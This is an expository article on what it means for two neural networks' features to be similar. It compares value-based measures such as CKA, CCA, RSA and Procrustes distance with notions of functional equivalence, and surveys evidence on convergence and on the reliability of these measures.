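# Should feature similarity in deep networks mean agreement in values or equivalence in function?

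## What is compared when we compare the features of two networks?

Feature similarity is the extent to which two neural networks, or two parts of one network, have learned the same thing. Some researchers use the phrase to mean that the internal values agree when the inputs are the same. Others mean that the compared parts play the same role in producing the output. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues survey measures of both kinds and warn that two networks can have similar internal values but different outputs, or the reverse.

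A neural network passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, often called neurons, and each unit produces one number for a given input, called its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases, usually from random starting values, until the output is right on most of the training examples. The layers that come after a given layer are its downstream layers. In a plain layered network, each downstream layer receives only the activations of the layer before it and has no access to the photograph.

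Suppose we run N photographs through a network and record the activations of one layer with d units. The layer's representation is the resulting table, with N rows and d columns. Each row holds the layer's activations for one photograph, and each column holds one unit's activations across all the photographs. If we run the same photographs through a second network, the rows of the two tables correspond, but the columns do not, because nothing matches the seventh unit of one network to the seventh unit of the other. Most of the difficulty in comparing features comes from this lack of correspondence between units.

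### Units, directions and dictionary entries

The word "feature" has several meanings in this literature, the simplest being a single unit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected the units of text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, line length or negation. But many units respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to assign each one a single meaning.

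A feature can also be a direction. The activations of d units on one input are the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is given by a list of d weights. The feature's value on an input is the weighted sum of the activations. A single unit is the special case in which that unit has weight one and the rest have weight zero. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes treating features as directions as the prevailing framework in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks compute. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) counts any subspace as a feature, including a plane, and leaves whether the subspace means anything to further evidence.

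The most recent usage comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If **a** stands for the activations on one input, the approximation, which *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) sets out in words, is

**a** ≈ z₁**u**₁ + z₂**u**₂ + … + z_K**u**_K

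where the **u**'s are fixed directions, K is usually much larger than the number of units, and all but a few of the z's are zero on any given input. The feature is the entry, and its value on an input is its coefficient z.

Dictionary entries are distinct from units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026; first version 2024) reports a test of this on a dictionary of about a million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. For a random sample of entries, the researchers looked for the best-correlated unit in all the preceding layers, and in 82% of cases the correlation was 0.3 or lower. The dictionary's finer vocabulary has a drawback. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that the interpreter's own procedure produces the dictionary, whereas the architecture fixes the units. Two people who train different autoencoders on the same network may therefore end up with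 different lists of its features.

In all three usages, a feature yields one number per input. We can therefore always compare two features by checking whether their numbers match on the same inputs.

### Why the raw numbers hardly ever agree

They almost never do, and a network with two units is enough to show why. Let the inputs be x₁ and x₂, and let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),  y = h₁ + h₂.

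The output y is the absolute difference between the two inputs. It stays the same if we list the units in the opposite order and move their weights with them. It also stays the same if we keep the order but double the first unit's incoming weights, so that it computes max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂), and halve its outgoing weight, so that y = ½h₁ + h₂.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Original activations | After reordering | After rescaling | Output, all three |
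|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 4, 0 | 2 |
| (1, 4) | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| (5, 2) | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 6, 0 | 3 |

Rescaling a ReLU layer's units by positive factors, or reordering them, changes the recorded activations but not the network's output for any input. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) gives the algebra for a layer of any width. The network is f(x) = Vσ(Wx + b) + c, where W and b hold the incoming weights and biases, σ is the ReLU, and V holds the outgoing weights. Rescaling replaces W by DW, b by Db and V by VD⁻¹, where D is a diagonal matrix with a positive scaling factor for each unit. Because max(0, kz) = k·max(0, z) for any positive k, we have σ(Dz) = Dσ(z), so the new network computes VD⁻¹Dσ(Wx + b) + c, and D⁻¹D cancels. Reordering replaces the same weights and biases by PW,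 Pb and VPᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix, and PᵀP cancels in the same way.

A layer of d units therefore has d free scaling factors and d! possible orders, or about 10¹⁵⁰ orders for a layer of 96 units. Reordering the units leaves the network's function unchanged whatever activation they use, but rescaling them by arbitrary positive factors does so only with ReLU or a similar activation.

Deng and colleagues also prove that, within a broad class of well-behaved maps, only these two changes and their combinations preserve the output at every setting of the weights. Particular networks allow more changes. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue these extra cases, which include units that duplicate one another and groups of units whose contributions cancel. They do not contradict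 the proof, because they need special weights or additional units. In the simplest case, a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, so it can compute anything without affecting the output, but it still has a column in the table of activations.

### Agreement in values and equivalence in function

Exact equality of the recorded activations is the wrong test, and two other criteria can replace it. Value-level agreement means that the activations of two features or layers match on the same inputs, exactly or after a permitted transformation. Functional equivalence means that two features perform the same function in their networks.

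A permitted transformation is a change we choose not to count as a difference, such as reordering the units or rotating the space they span. Most papers call agreement in values "representational similarity". Klabunde and colleagues list more than thirty scores for it, which differ largely in the transformations they permit.

"The same work" is harder to define, because researchers use "functional" in different ways. Deng and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent when they give the same output on every input in a stated domain. *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (Chen, Zhou and Yan, 2023) applies the term to internal features, when one network's features can replace the other's through an invertible transformation. Neither usage covers which information a layer carries, or what would happen if someone changed it. It helps to distinguish four senses, which a single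 invented example can illustrate. Suppose two networks name the bird in a photograph, one relying on shape (the length of the legs, the curve of the bill) and the other on plumage.

If each species in a collection of ordinary photographs has its own outline and its own colours, the two networks could name every picture the same way and so have the *same outputs* on that collection. Their outputs would differ on an albino crow or a silhouette against the sky, so a claim that two networks have the same outputs must always state the set of inputs. On inputs of zeros and ones, the little network above computes "exclusive or", which is one when the inputs differ and zero when they are equal. The formula max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives the same four answers, but at (½, ½) it gives one where the network gives zero. Training can also produce such differences. Theiss and colleagues trained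 two-unit ReLU networks on exclusive or from random starts and obtained six distinct solutions, in two families that solve the task with different functions.

Suppose we cut both bird networks in the middle and feed the shape network's activations through a simple trained map into the downstream layers of the plumage network. If the joined network still names the birds correctly, the layers are *exchangeable* in the sense that the shape layer can replace the plumage layer. This may well succeed, because the map can turn the code for a heron's outline into the code for a grey back and a black crest, and the downstream layers need only numbers in their usual form. But it may fail even when the two full networks agree on every picture, if the shape network has not yet computed anything at the cut that a simple map could convert. The map must be simple because a large enough one would itself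 be a bird classifier.

*Same task information.* We train a separate probe, typically a small classifier, on each of the two layers, without joining the networks, and measure how well it identifies the species. If the scores are equal, the layers hold the same information about species for a probe of that power. A more powerful probe might reveal a difference or remove one. So might a different task. For many birds, the plumage layer would be the better guide to whether the individual is male or female. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of such work on language between 2016 and 2019, which tested whether syntactic categories or sentence length could be extracted from a layer's activations. A positive result doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

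Two features have the *same causal role* if the networks produce and use them in the same way, so that interventions on them have matching effects. Colouring a crow white in a photograph, without changing its outline, is likely to change the plumage network's answer but not the shape network's. The features of these two networks therefore differ in causal role, even if they match on the other three criteria. We can also intervene inside the networks, by setting a feature to zero and observing the output. Joshi and colleagues stress that evidence about which activations accompany a behaviour does not justify claims about what would happen if we changed them.

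### Where the question came from

Networks with different random starting weights often end up about equally accurate. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether such networks learn the same features or different ones that happen to perform alike. They trained four image classifiers, closely modelled on AlexNet (2012), on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The classifiers differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

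They then ran ImageNet's validation photographs through the networks and correlated every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of another. This handles both freedoms of the two-unit example, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of a unit's activations and the search for its best partner doesn't depend on the unit's position.

Some units had nearly perfect counterparts in the other network, but others had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share of units without such a partner was 17% in the first layer, rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three, and fell to 75% in the fifth. Li and colleagues saw two possible explanations. The networks may have learned different things, or one-to-one pairing may be too strict. For example, if one network covers human faces with six units and another with five, one of the six will have no good partner even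 though both networks cover the same ground. When the team instead predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, a handful of units was enough for a fairly good prediction in the first two layers. Predictions for the deeper layers were poor, and the team could not fully explain why. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same question with a more formal theory of matching.

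Chen and colleagues argue that calling two features "similar" leaves undefined when they would be the same, because features at a distance of exactly zero hardly exist in practice and the available measures ignore different transformations. The cutoff of 0.5 illustrates their complaint, since a stricter one could only have left more units without a partner. Their alternative is to define sameness by what the next layer computes from the features. The objection seems right about "same", but it is weaker against comparisons of degree, since the average correlation between paired units, which involves no cutoff, was also highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth.

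### Transfer and counting

The choice of definition matters when someone wants to apply a finding about one network to another. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active on photographs of dogs, and shows that setting it to zero stops the network from labelling dogs correctly. A second network has a feature whose values correlate with those of the first at 0.9. The description of when the first feature is active will more or less apply to the second, but the correlation does not test whether the second has the same causal role, so the researcher would have to set it to zero as well to find out.

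Even within a single network, a feature's values can be an uncertain guide to its effects. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that dictionary features with clear descriptions of when they are active may have weak or unexpected effects on the output. Joshi and colleagues point to cases where a reader extracts a concept from a layer with high accuracy, but pushing the activations along the reader's direction does not reliably change behaviour. Agreement in values between two networks is unlikely to be a better guide to effects.

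The number of features in a network also depends on when two features count as the same. According to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), one team decomposed a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, and a later effort extracted roughly 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet. Such totals are not necessarily the number of things a network has learned. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that where a network encodes something as a continuous curved surface, the dictionary tends to split the surface among many localised, partly redundant entries. Chen and colleagues propose counting a layer's features only up to functional equivalence, so that several features that can replace one another count as one.

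## How is agreement in values measured, and what has it shown?

The raw activations of two layers hardly ever match, so comparing layers by their values requires deciding beforehand which differences to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues formalize this decision using a group T of transformations, such as all reorderings of a representation's columns. Two representations R and R′ are equivalent with respect to T if some member of T turns R into R′. A measure is invariant to T if applying any members of T to the two representations leaves its score unchanged. Ideally, a measure is invariant to all the transformations we regard as harmless and to no others.

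Six groups of transformations recur in the literature. Permutations reorder the units. Orthogonal transformations include permutations, rotations and reflections, all of which preserve the distances between inputs. Invertible linear transformations, which replace R by RA for some invertible matrix A, can also stretch some directions more than others and so change which inputs lie close together. Isotropic scaling multiplies the table by one positive number, and translation adds the same list of constants to every row. Affine transformations combine an invertible linear transformation with a translation, and they contain the other five groups.

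Which differences a similarity measure should ignore depends on what the numbers mean. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating these embeddings mixes the axes, so it makes no sense to treat the rotated version as equivalent. The problem is even clearer with a network's outputs. If we ignored the order of the output units, a classifier that confidently labels a set of pictures "cat" would count as equivalent to one that confidently labels the same pictures "dog".

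### Five measures

Let X and Y be the tables for two layers on the same N inputs, with each column's mean subtracted, and let ‖M‖² be the sum of the squared entries of a table M.

Best-match correlation, the method of Li, Yosinski and colleagues, pairs each unit of one layer with a unit of the other and averages the correlations:

(1/d) · Σⱼ corr(xⱼ, y_m(j))

Here xⱼ is the column of unit j, and m(j) is the unit matched to it. We can match each unit to the one it correlates with most strongly, or require the matches to be one-to-one.

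Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares weighted sums of units instead of single units. It looks for the weights w and v that make the two sums as highly correlated as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv)

CCA then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on until one layer has no directions left. The usual score is the average of the ρ's. Because the weights can undo any invertible linear transformation, applying one to either layer doesn't change the score. Two variants reduce the influence of low-variance directions. SVCCA first discards the directions with the least variance, usually keeping 99% of the total variance, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the layer's activity.

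The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one table to bring it as close as possible to the other, and reports what is left over:

min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

The minimum is over all orthogonal matrices Q. ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main axes. Zero means a perfect fit. If we first scale both tables so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, the result lies between 0 and 2.

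Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals and even species. For every pair of N inputs, we compute the distance between their activations in each layer, then correlate the two layers' lists of N(N − 1)/2 distances. This doesn't require matching units between the layers. The result depends on the kind of distance, because rotating a layer's activation space leaves straight-line distances unchanged but can change distances based on the correlation between two inputs' activations.

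Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, follows a similar plan. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks, and its linear form has become the most common measure:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA compares two layers, X and Y, through the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ. The entry of XXᵀ for inputs i and j is the dot product of their rows in X, which measures how similarly the layer responds to them. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each written out as one long list. It equals 1 when both layers arrange the inputs in the same way relative to one another, up to overall size.

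### One layer and three altered copies

Suppose layer A has two units that copy the input, and we record their outputs on the inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the corners of a square. We compare layer A with three altered copies. The first swaps the two units. The second rotates the square by 45 degrees, so its units output (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The third triples the first unit's output, which turns the square into a rectangle.

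| Measure | Units swapped | Rotated by 45° | First unit tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-match correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Canonical correlation (mean) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, tables scaled to norm 1 (0 is perfect) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| RSA with straight-line distances | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |

Best-match correlation falls under rotation because each rotated unit is an equal mixture of two uncorrelated columns, so its correlation with either is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Tripling a unit doesn't change its correlations, but it changes the shape formed by the inputs from a square to a rectangle. The original columns are uncorrelated and have squared length 4, so XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀX has 12 and 4, and YᵀY has 36 and 4. CKA is then (144 + 16)/(√32 × √1312) ≈ 0.78. For RSA, the square has four sides of 2 and two diagonals of 2.83, while the rectangle has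 sides of 2 and 6 and diagonals of 6.32, and the two sets of distances correlate at 0.56. Correlating the ranks of the distances, which is also common, would give 0.87.

Choosing a measure therefore means choosing in advance which differences count. The three copies hold exactly the same information as the original, and we can't tell from the data whether a rotation should lower the score. Researchers who care about individual units will want it to, but those who treat a layer as a space of directions will not.

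One option is for a measure to ignore any change that the next layer could undo. If the next layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W, we can replace X by XA and W by A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, without changing anything downstream. Raghu and colleagues, who developed SVCCA, therefore argued that a measure should ignore every invertible linear transformation. Only canonical correlation gets all three copies right by that standard.

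Kornblith and colleagues reject the argument for three reasons. First, they prove that any measure with this invariance gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many units as inputs. Weighted sums of those units can reproduce any list of values, one per input, so each such layer can be predicted perfectly from any other. This can happen in practice, because a layer of a convolutional image network can have more activations than there are images in the training set. Second, training depends on scale, since gradient descent learns directions of high variance first. Third, networks with different random starts develop similar large principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), and a measure that ignores scale would give these no more weight than directions with little variation.

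The theorem is hard to avoid without more inputs. The other two reasons concern how networks acquire their representations, so someone who only wants to know what a layer contributes to the output could reasonably ignore them.

### Matching units and matching layers

Li, Yosinski and colleagues matched individual units between networks and found that many first-layer units have close counterparts in another network, but few deeper ones do. Wang, Hu and colleagues later developed a theory that lets groups of units match. Two groups match if weighted sums of the units in either group can approximate each unit in the other to within a relative error ε, and the score is the share of all units that belong to the largest such match. The largest matches were very small in the intermediate layers. Compared by single units or small groups, then, networks that differ only in their random start look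 rather different inside.

Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should be able to match corresponding layers in two networks that have the same architecture but different random starts. The fifth layer of one, for example, should be most similar to the fifth layer of the other. They trained ten convolutional networks with ten layers each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and counted how often each measure found the corresponding layer. Linear CKA succeeded in 99.3% of cases. Linear regression, which predicts one layer's units from the other's, succeeded in 45.4%, PWCCA in 11.1% and mean canonical correlation in 1.4%, compared with roughly 10% for guessing. The gap was much smaller for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, whose layers all have the same width. Every measure did better than chance on them, and one of the CCA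 scores was among the best.

The check assumes that layers at the same depth learn the same thing, which is part of what it might seem to show. It is still informative, because the formula for CKA does not refer to depth, and a measure that responded only to noise could not recover the order of the layers.

Kornblith and colleagues then used CKA to compare networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that their early layers were similar and their late layers less so. When they made a network eight times deeper, CKA showed that more than half of its layers were nearly the same as the last. Classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so in this case comparing values had correctly identified layers that contributed little. In the layer before the output, two networks agreed only within a subspace of about ten dimensions,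 the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

### Do large models converge?

The most ambitious claim based on agreement in values is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks grow more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks differ in architecture, training objective and kind of data. The name alludes to Plato's forms, with photographs and sentences as shadows of the same world.

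Huh and colleagues tested this on pairs of images and captions. A vision model processes the images, a language model processes the captions, and the question is whether the two place the same pairs close together. Their main measure was mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. For each pair i, we find the k nearest neighbours in the vision model, N_X(i), and in the language model, N_Y(i), and average the share they have in common:

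(1/N) · Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k set to 10, the overlap rose with the models' capability. The measure depends on which points are nearest neighbours, not on how close they are. In the four-corner example with k = 2, even the copy with the tripled unit gets a perfect score, because each corner's two nearest neighbours are still the adjacent corners.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the evidence for convergence comes from the size of the models. Their first concern is layer width, d. When the number of inputs, N, is limited, CKA is not near zero even for unrelated representations, because it adds up the squares of d × d small chance correlations between units. They show that this baseline grows in proportion to d/N while d is small compared with N. For independent Gaussian activations, a short calculation gives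 a baseline of about d/(N + d), which tends to 1 as the layer gets wider.

The effect can be large in practice. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), which studies how to tell whether one language model derives from another, notes that an existing method for this computes CKA from 200 inputs. For a layer of 4,096 units, the formula for Gaussian activations would give two unrelated models a score of 0.95. This figure is only illustrative because real activations are not independent, but the study confirms that CKA can greatly overestimate similarity in this setting. A debiased version of CKA corrects the error.

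Model depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers seldom know which layers of two models to compare, so they often try every pair and report the highest score, which tends to rise by chance as they try more pairs. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum under chance is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where μ and σ describe the scores of unrelated layers, C is a constant and M is the number of pairs. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

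Their remedy works with any measure. They shuffle the rows of one table, so that each image is paired with the wrong caption, and recompute the score. Repeating this many times shows what scores arise when the rows are unrelated. They set any real score below a high percentile of the shuffled scores to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect score remains 1. If the reported figure is a maximum over layers, they take the same maximum after each shuffle.

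After this calibration, the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance mostly disappears, while mutual nearest neighbours and two related measures keep their upward trends, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises. This fits the mathematics, because the chance level of neighbour overlap, k/(N − 1), does not depend on width. But the distances to those neighbours do not agree, even locally. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhood relations.

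The meaning of a neighbour-overlap score depends on the size of the test set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extends the test from 1,024 image-caption pairs to a million, which gives each pair far more potential neighbours, and the overlap falls to about 1%. With ten neighbours per pair, chance would produce an overlap of about 1% among 1,024 pairs but only 0.001% among a million, so the remaining agreement is well above chance. However, identical representations would overlap completely at any scale, and the paper concludes that vision and language models share a coarse arrangement of the inputs but have not converged. For example, two models might both place a photograph of a heron among water birds but disagree about which water birds it most resembles.

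Global convergence is still disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that with activations prepared as Huh and colleagues did, calibrated CKA still trends in the same direction with language model size, both at middle depth and at the last layer. The disappearance of the trend may therefore depend partly on preprocessing. The paper also suggests giving up the search for a single verdict. It treats each measure, with its tolerance and protocol, as one criterion among many, and describes what two models share by the whole set of criteria they satisfy. This avoids the usual problems of relying on a single score, but it gives up the simple claim that made the original hypothesis attractive.

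### Do the scores follow performance?

Value-level measures are popular because they need only the activations of both layers on a common set of inputs, with no task, labels or further training of either network. The same formula can compare an image classifier with a language model, or a network with a brain. It may also reveal differences that nobody thought to test for, whereas comparing accuracy covers only the chosen tasks. It remains unclear whether a difference in the score corresponds to a difference that matters.

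Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested similarity measures in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that do not. They first compared copies of BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 units, trained from different random starts. PWCCA was too sensitive to the random start. Under this measure, the seventh layer of one copy was further from the seventh layer of another copy than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did much better, and could distinguish the other copy's seventh layer from the fourth or tenth layer of the same network.

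For the opposite test, they removed principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe on the rest to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between two random initializations. In BERT's last layer, CKA detected the change only after they had removed 97% of the components, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The Procrustes distance detected it with about 85% removed and accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% removed and accuracy at 75%.

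This happens because CKA gives the most weight to the components with the largest variance. It sums the squared overlaps between the principal components of the two layers, multiplying each overlap by the variances of both components. If we delete the second unit of the rectangle in the earlier example, half of the input cannot be recovered, but CKA between the rectangle and what is left is still 36/√1312, or 0.99. Tripling a unit lowered CKA much more, even though the next layer could undo it by dividing by three.

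Ding and colleagues then made the test quantitative. They took the most accurate representation in each collection as a reference and asked whether representations further from it in value were also further from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings are identical.

| What varies between the representations | Performance compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
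|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer (BERT) | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Random start and deleted components (BERT) | Probe: sentiment of reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of final training (BERT) | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random start of both training stages (smaller BERT) | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
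| Random start of both training stages (smaller BERT) | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Random start (image classifier) | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The third row is the best evidence in favour of comparing values. The hundred models in that test performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances computed from ordinary sentences alone still gave some indication of which models would fail. In the last three rows, the correlations are weak or close to zero. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models in those tests may have differed too little in accuracy for a stronger correlation to appear. Even so, people ask whether two networks have learned the same features especially when the networks differ only in their random start, and in most of these tests the score was a poor predictor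 of how such networks would differ on unfamiliar inputs.

### Moving the score without changing the behaviour

If CKA can stay high while performance falls, it can also fall while performance stays the same. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove this for a simple change. Take a copy of a representation, leave a subset S of the inputs where it is, and shift all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

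[ρ/(1 − ρ)] · (‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

where ρ is the share of inputs in S, the means refer to the original activations, and D, the participation ratio, estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. In the four-corner example with S a single corner, ρ is ¼, the middle factor is 1 and D is 2, so CKA drops from 1 to 0.47.

CKA subtracts the mean, so moving one point has the same effect on the score as moving all the others in the opposite direction. With 10,000 inputs, the first factor is about 1/10,000, and a single outlier can bring the score almost to zero even though the other 9,999 points keep their positions relative to one another. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement, the shift doesn't affect that layer's output.

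Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They shifted a subset of the last hidden layer's activations in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA fell quickly to zero, although a single linear classifier could still classify both versions with more than 90% accuracy. They also created two artificial clouds of 10,000 points each and moved one away from the other. CKA dropped below 0.2, even though all distances within each cloud stayed the same. A version of CKA that emphasises very short distances did not change, a difference similar to the contrast between global and local measures in the debate over convergence.

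In one experiment, they retrained the CIFAR-10 network to keep its outputs while changing its CKA map, the grid of scores between all pairs of its layers. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. Accuracy was 85.5% when they made all the layers look alike and 85.4% when they made them all look different. They also made the map resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In a network whose layers they had made to look alike, training had shifted part of a single class away from everything else, much as the theorem would suggest.

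These networks gave the same or nearly the same outputs as before on photographs like those in the training set, but their internal computation may well have changed. The experiment therefore shows that CKA does not track sameness of outputs, and leaves open how it relates to the other senses of functional equivalence. Davari and colleagues do not mean to discredit CKA, and they note that some of the changes they describe may be rare in practice. But outliers also occur naturally. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) had traced a conspicuous block of high CKA scores in very large networks to a few dominant inputs, so a researcher who sees such a block should check whether it remains when those inputs are removed.

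### Which measures tell families of models apart?

Besides accuracy, a measure can also be judged by whether it assigns higher similarity to models built and trained in the same way than to models from different families. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) applied this test in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, first posted in 2025, using 35 vision models all trained on the same version of ImageNet. The families differed in architecture, mainly convolutional networks and transformers, and in whether training used labels or was self-supervised, with the model learning from the images alone.

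Wu and colleagues measured the separation between families by d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity between them, divided by a pooled standard deviation. RSA scored 3.95, linear CKA 3.91, and soft matching, which extends best-match correlation to layers of unequal width, 3.59. Procrustes alignment scored 2.96, linear regression 2.09, PWCCA 1.55 and SVCCA 1.02. Among the measures that fit a map from one layer to the other, the separation shrank as the permitted maps became more flexible. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used the measures to tell apart regions of the visual cortex in brain scans of four people who had looked at the same 1,000 photographs. They left the two CCA measures out of that comparison because the scans had so many measuring points relative to photographs that the scores were inflated, a problem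 Kornblith and colleagues had predicted.

This list is not a ranking from best to worst. If two families arrange their inputs differently but a linear map converts one arrangement into the other, RSA will separate the families and linear regression will not. Each result will be correct for what the method measures. Wu and colleagues suggest that the information a linear map can reach may be more widely shared across families than the geometry is. A measure may separate families well because of differences that don't affect what the networks can do. PWCCA, second from last here, had the highest correlation with performance in two of the tests by Ding and colleagues.

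Wu and colleagues also combined all seven measures with a method from genetics that strengthens links on which several measures agree. The combined score had a d′ of 12.42, about three times that of the best single measure, although a procedure that reinforces clusters is bound to make them look more distinct. It put all the self-supervised models that learned by comparing images in one group, including both convolutional networks and transformers, so the training objective mattered more than the architecture. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that the objective is also the main influence on whether similarities between models on one set of images carry over to another, with architecture and size mattering less. A CKA score from one set of photographs may therefore predict the score on another set well for some kinds of model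 and poorly for others.

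## What makes two features functionally equivalent?

A CKA score can drop to almost zero while a classifier keeps working, because the formula leaves out the layers that use the activations. Chen and colleagues include those layers in their definition, which counts features as the same if the next layer computes the same thing from them, apart from an invertible change of coordinates.

Take two networks, A and B, with the same architecture but different weights. For an input x, let Aₗ(x) and Bₗ(x) be the activations of layer l in each network, and let fₗ be the function that A's layer l applies to what it receives (weights, biases and ReLU together). The networks have functionally equivalent features if each layer has an invertible map τₗ such that, for every input x in a set D,

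τₗ₊₁(Bₗ₊₁(x)) = fₗ₊₁(τₗ(Bₗ(x)))  for l = 1, …, L − 1

where L is the number of layers. Both sides start from B's activations in layer l. On the right, we convert them into A's format and then apply A's next layer. On the left, we apply B's own next layer and convert the result. The two routes must give the same numbers.

The two-unit network that computes |x₁ − x₂| and its rescaled copy satisfy the definition. Let A be the original and B the copy whose first unit is doubled. On the input (3, 1), B's units output 4 and 0. The map τ₁ halves the first number, which gives 2 and 0, and A's output layer adds these to get 2. B's own output layer also gives 2, so τ₂ can leave the output unchanged. The same maps work for every input. For a reordered copy, τ₁ would swap the two numbers instead of halving the first.

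Chen and colleagues express this in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. A category consists of objects joined by arrows. In this case, the objects are the shapes of the input, of each layer's activations and of the output, and the arrows are the types of layer that connect them. A functor is a choice of weights, which turns every arrow into a specific function. A natural isomorphism between two functors is a family of invertible maps, one for each object. For every arrow, applying the first functor's function and then mapping the result gives the same output as mapping the input and then applying the second functor's function.

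This adds two requirements that are easy to miss in the equation. The maps form a single family, so the τₗ that ends one comparison must also begin the next, and we cannot fit a new map for each pair of layers. The input is also an object, so there is a map τ₀ and a comparison for the first layer:

τ₁(B₁(x)) = f₁(τ₀(x))

The equation in the paper starts at l = 1 and omits this case, so A's first-layer weights never appear in it. If we copied B and set the copy's first-layer weights and biases to zero, the equation would still hold with every τ equal to the identity, even though the copy would give the same answer for every photograph.

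### What follows if both networks see the same input

When we show both networks the same photographs, τ₀ is the identity, the map that changes nothing. The first two comparisons then become

τ₁(B₁(x)) = f₁(x) = A₁(x)

τ₂(B₂(x)) = f₂(τ₁(B₁(x))) = f₂(A₁(x)) = A₂(x)

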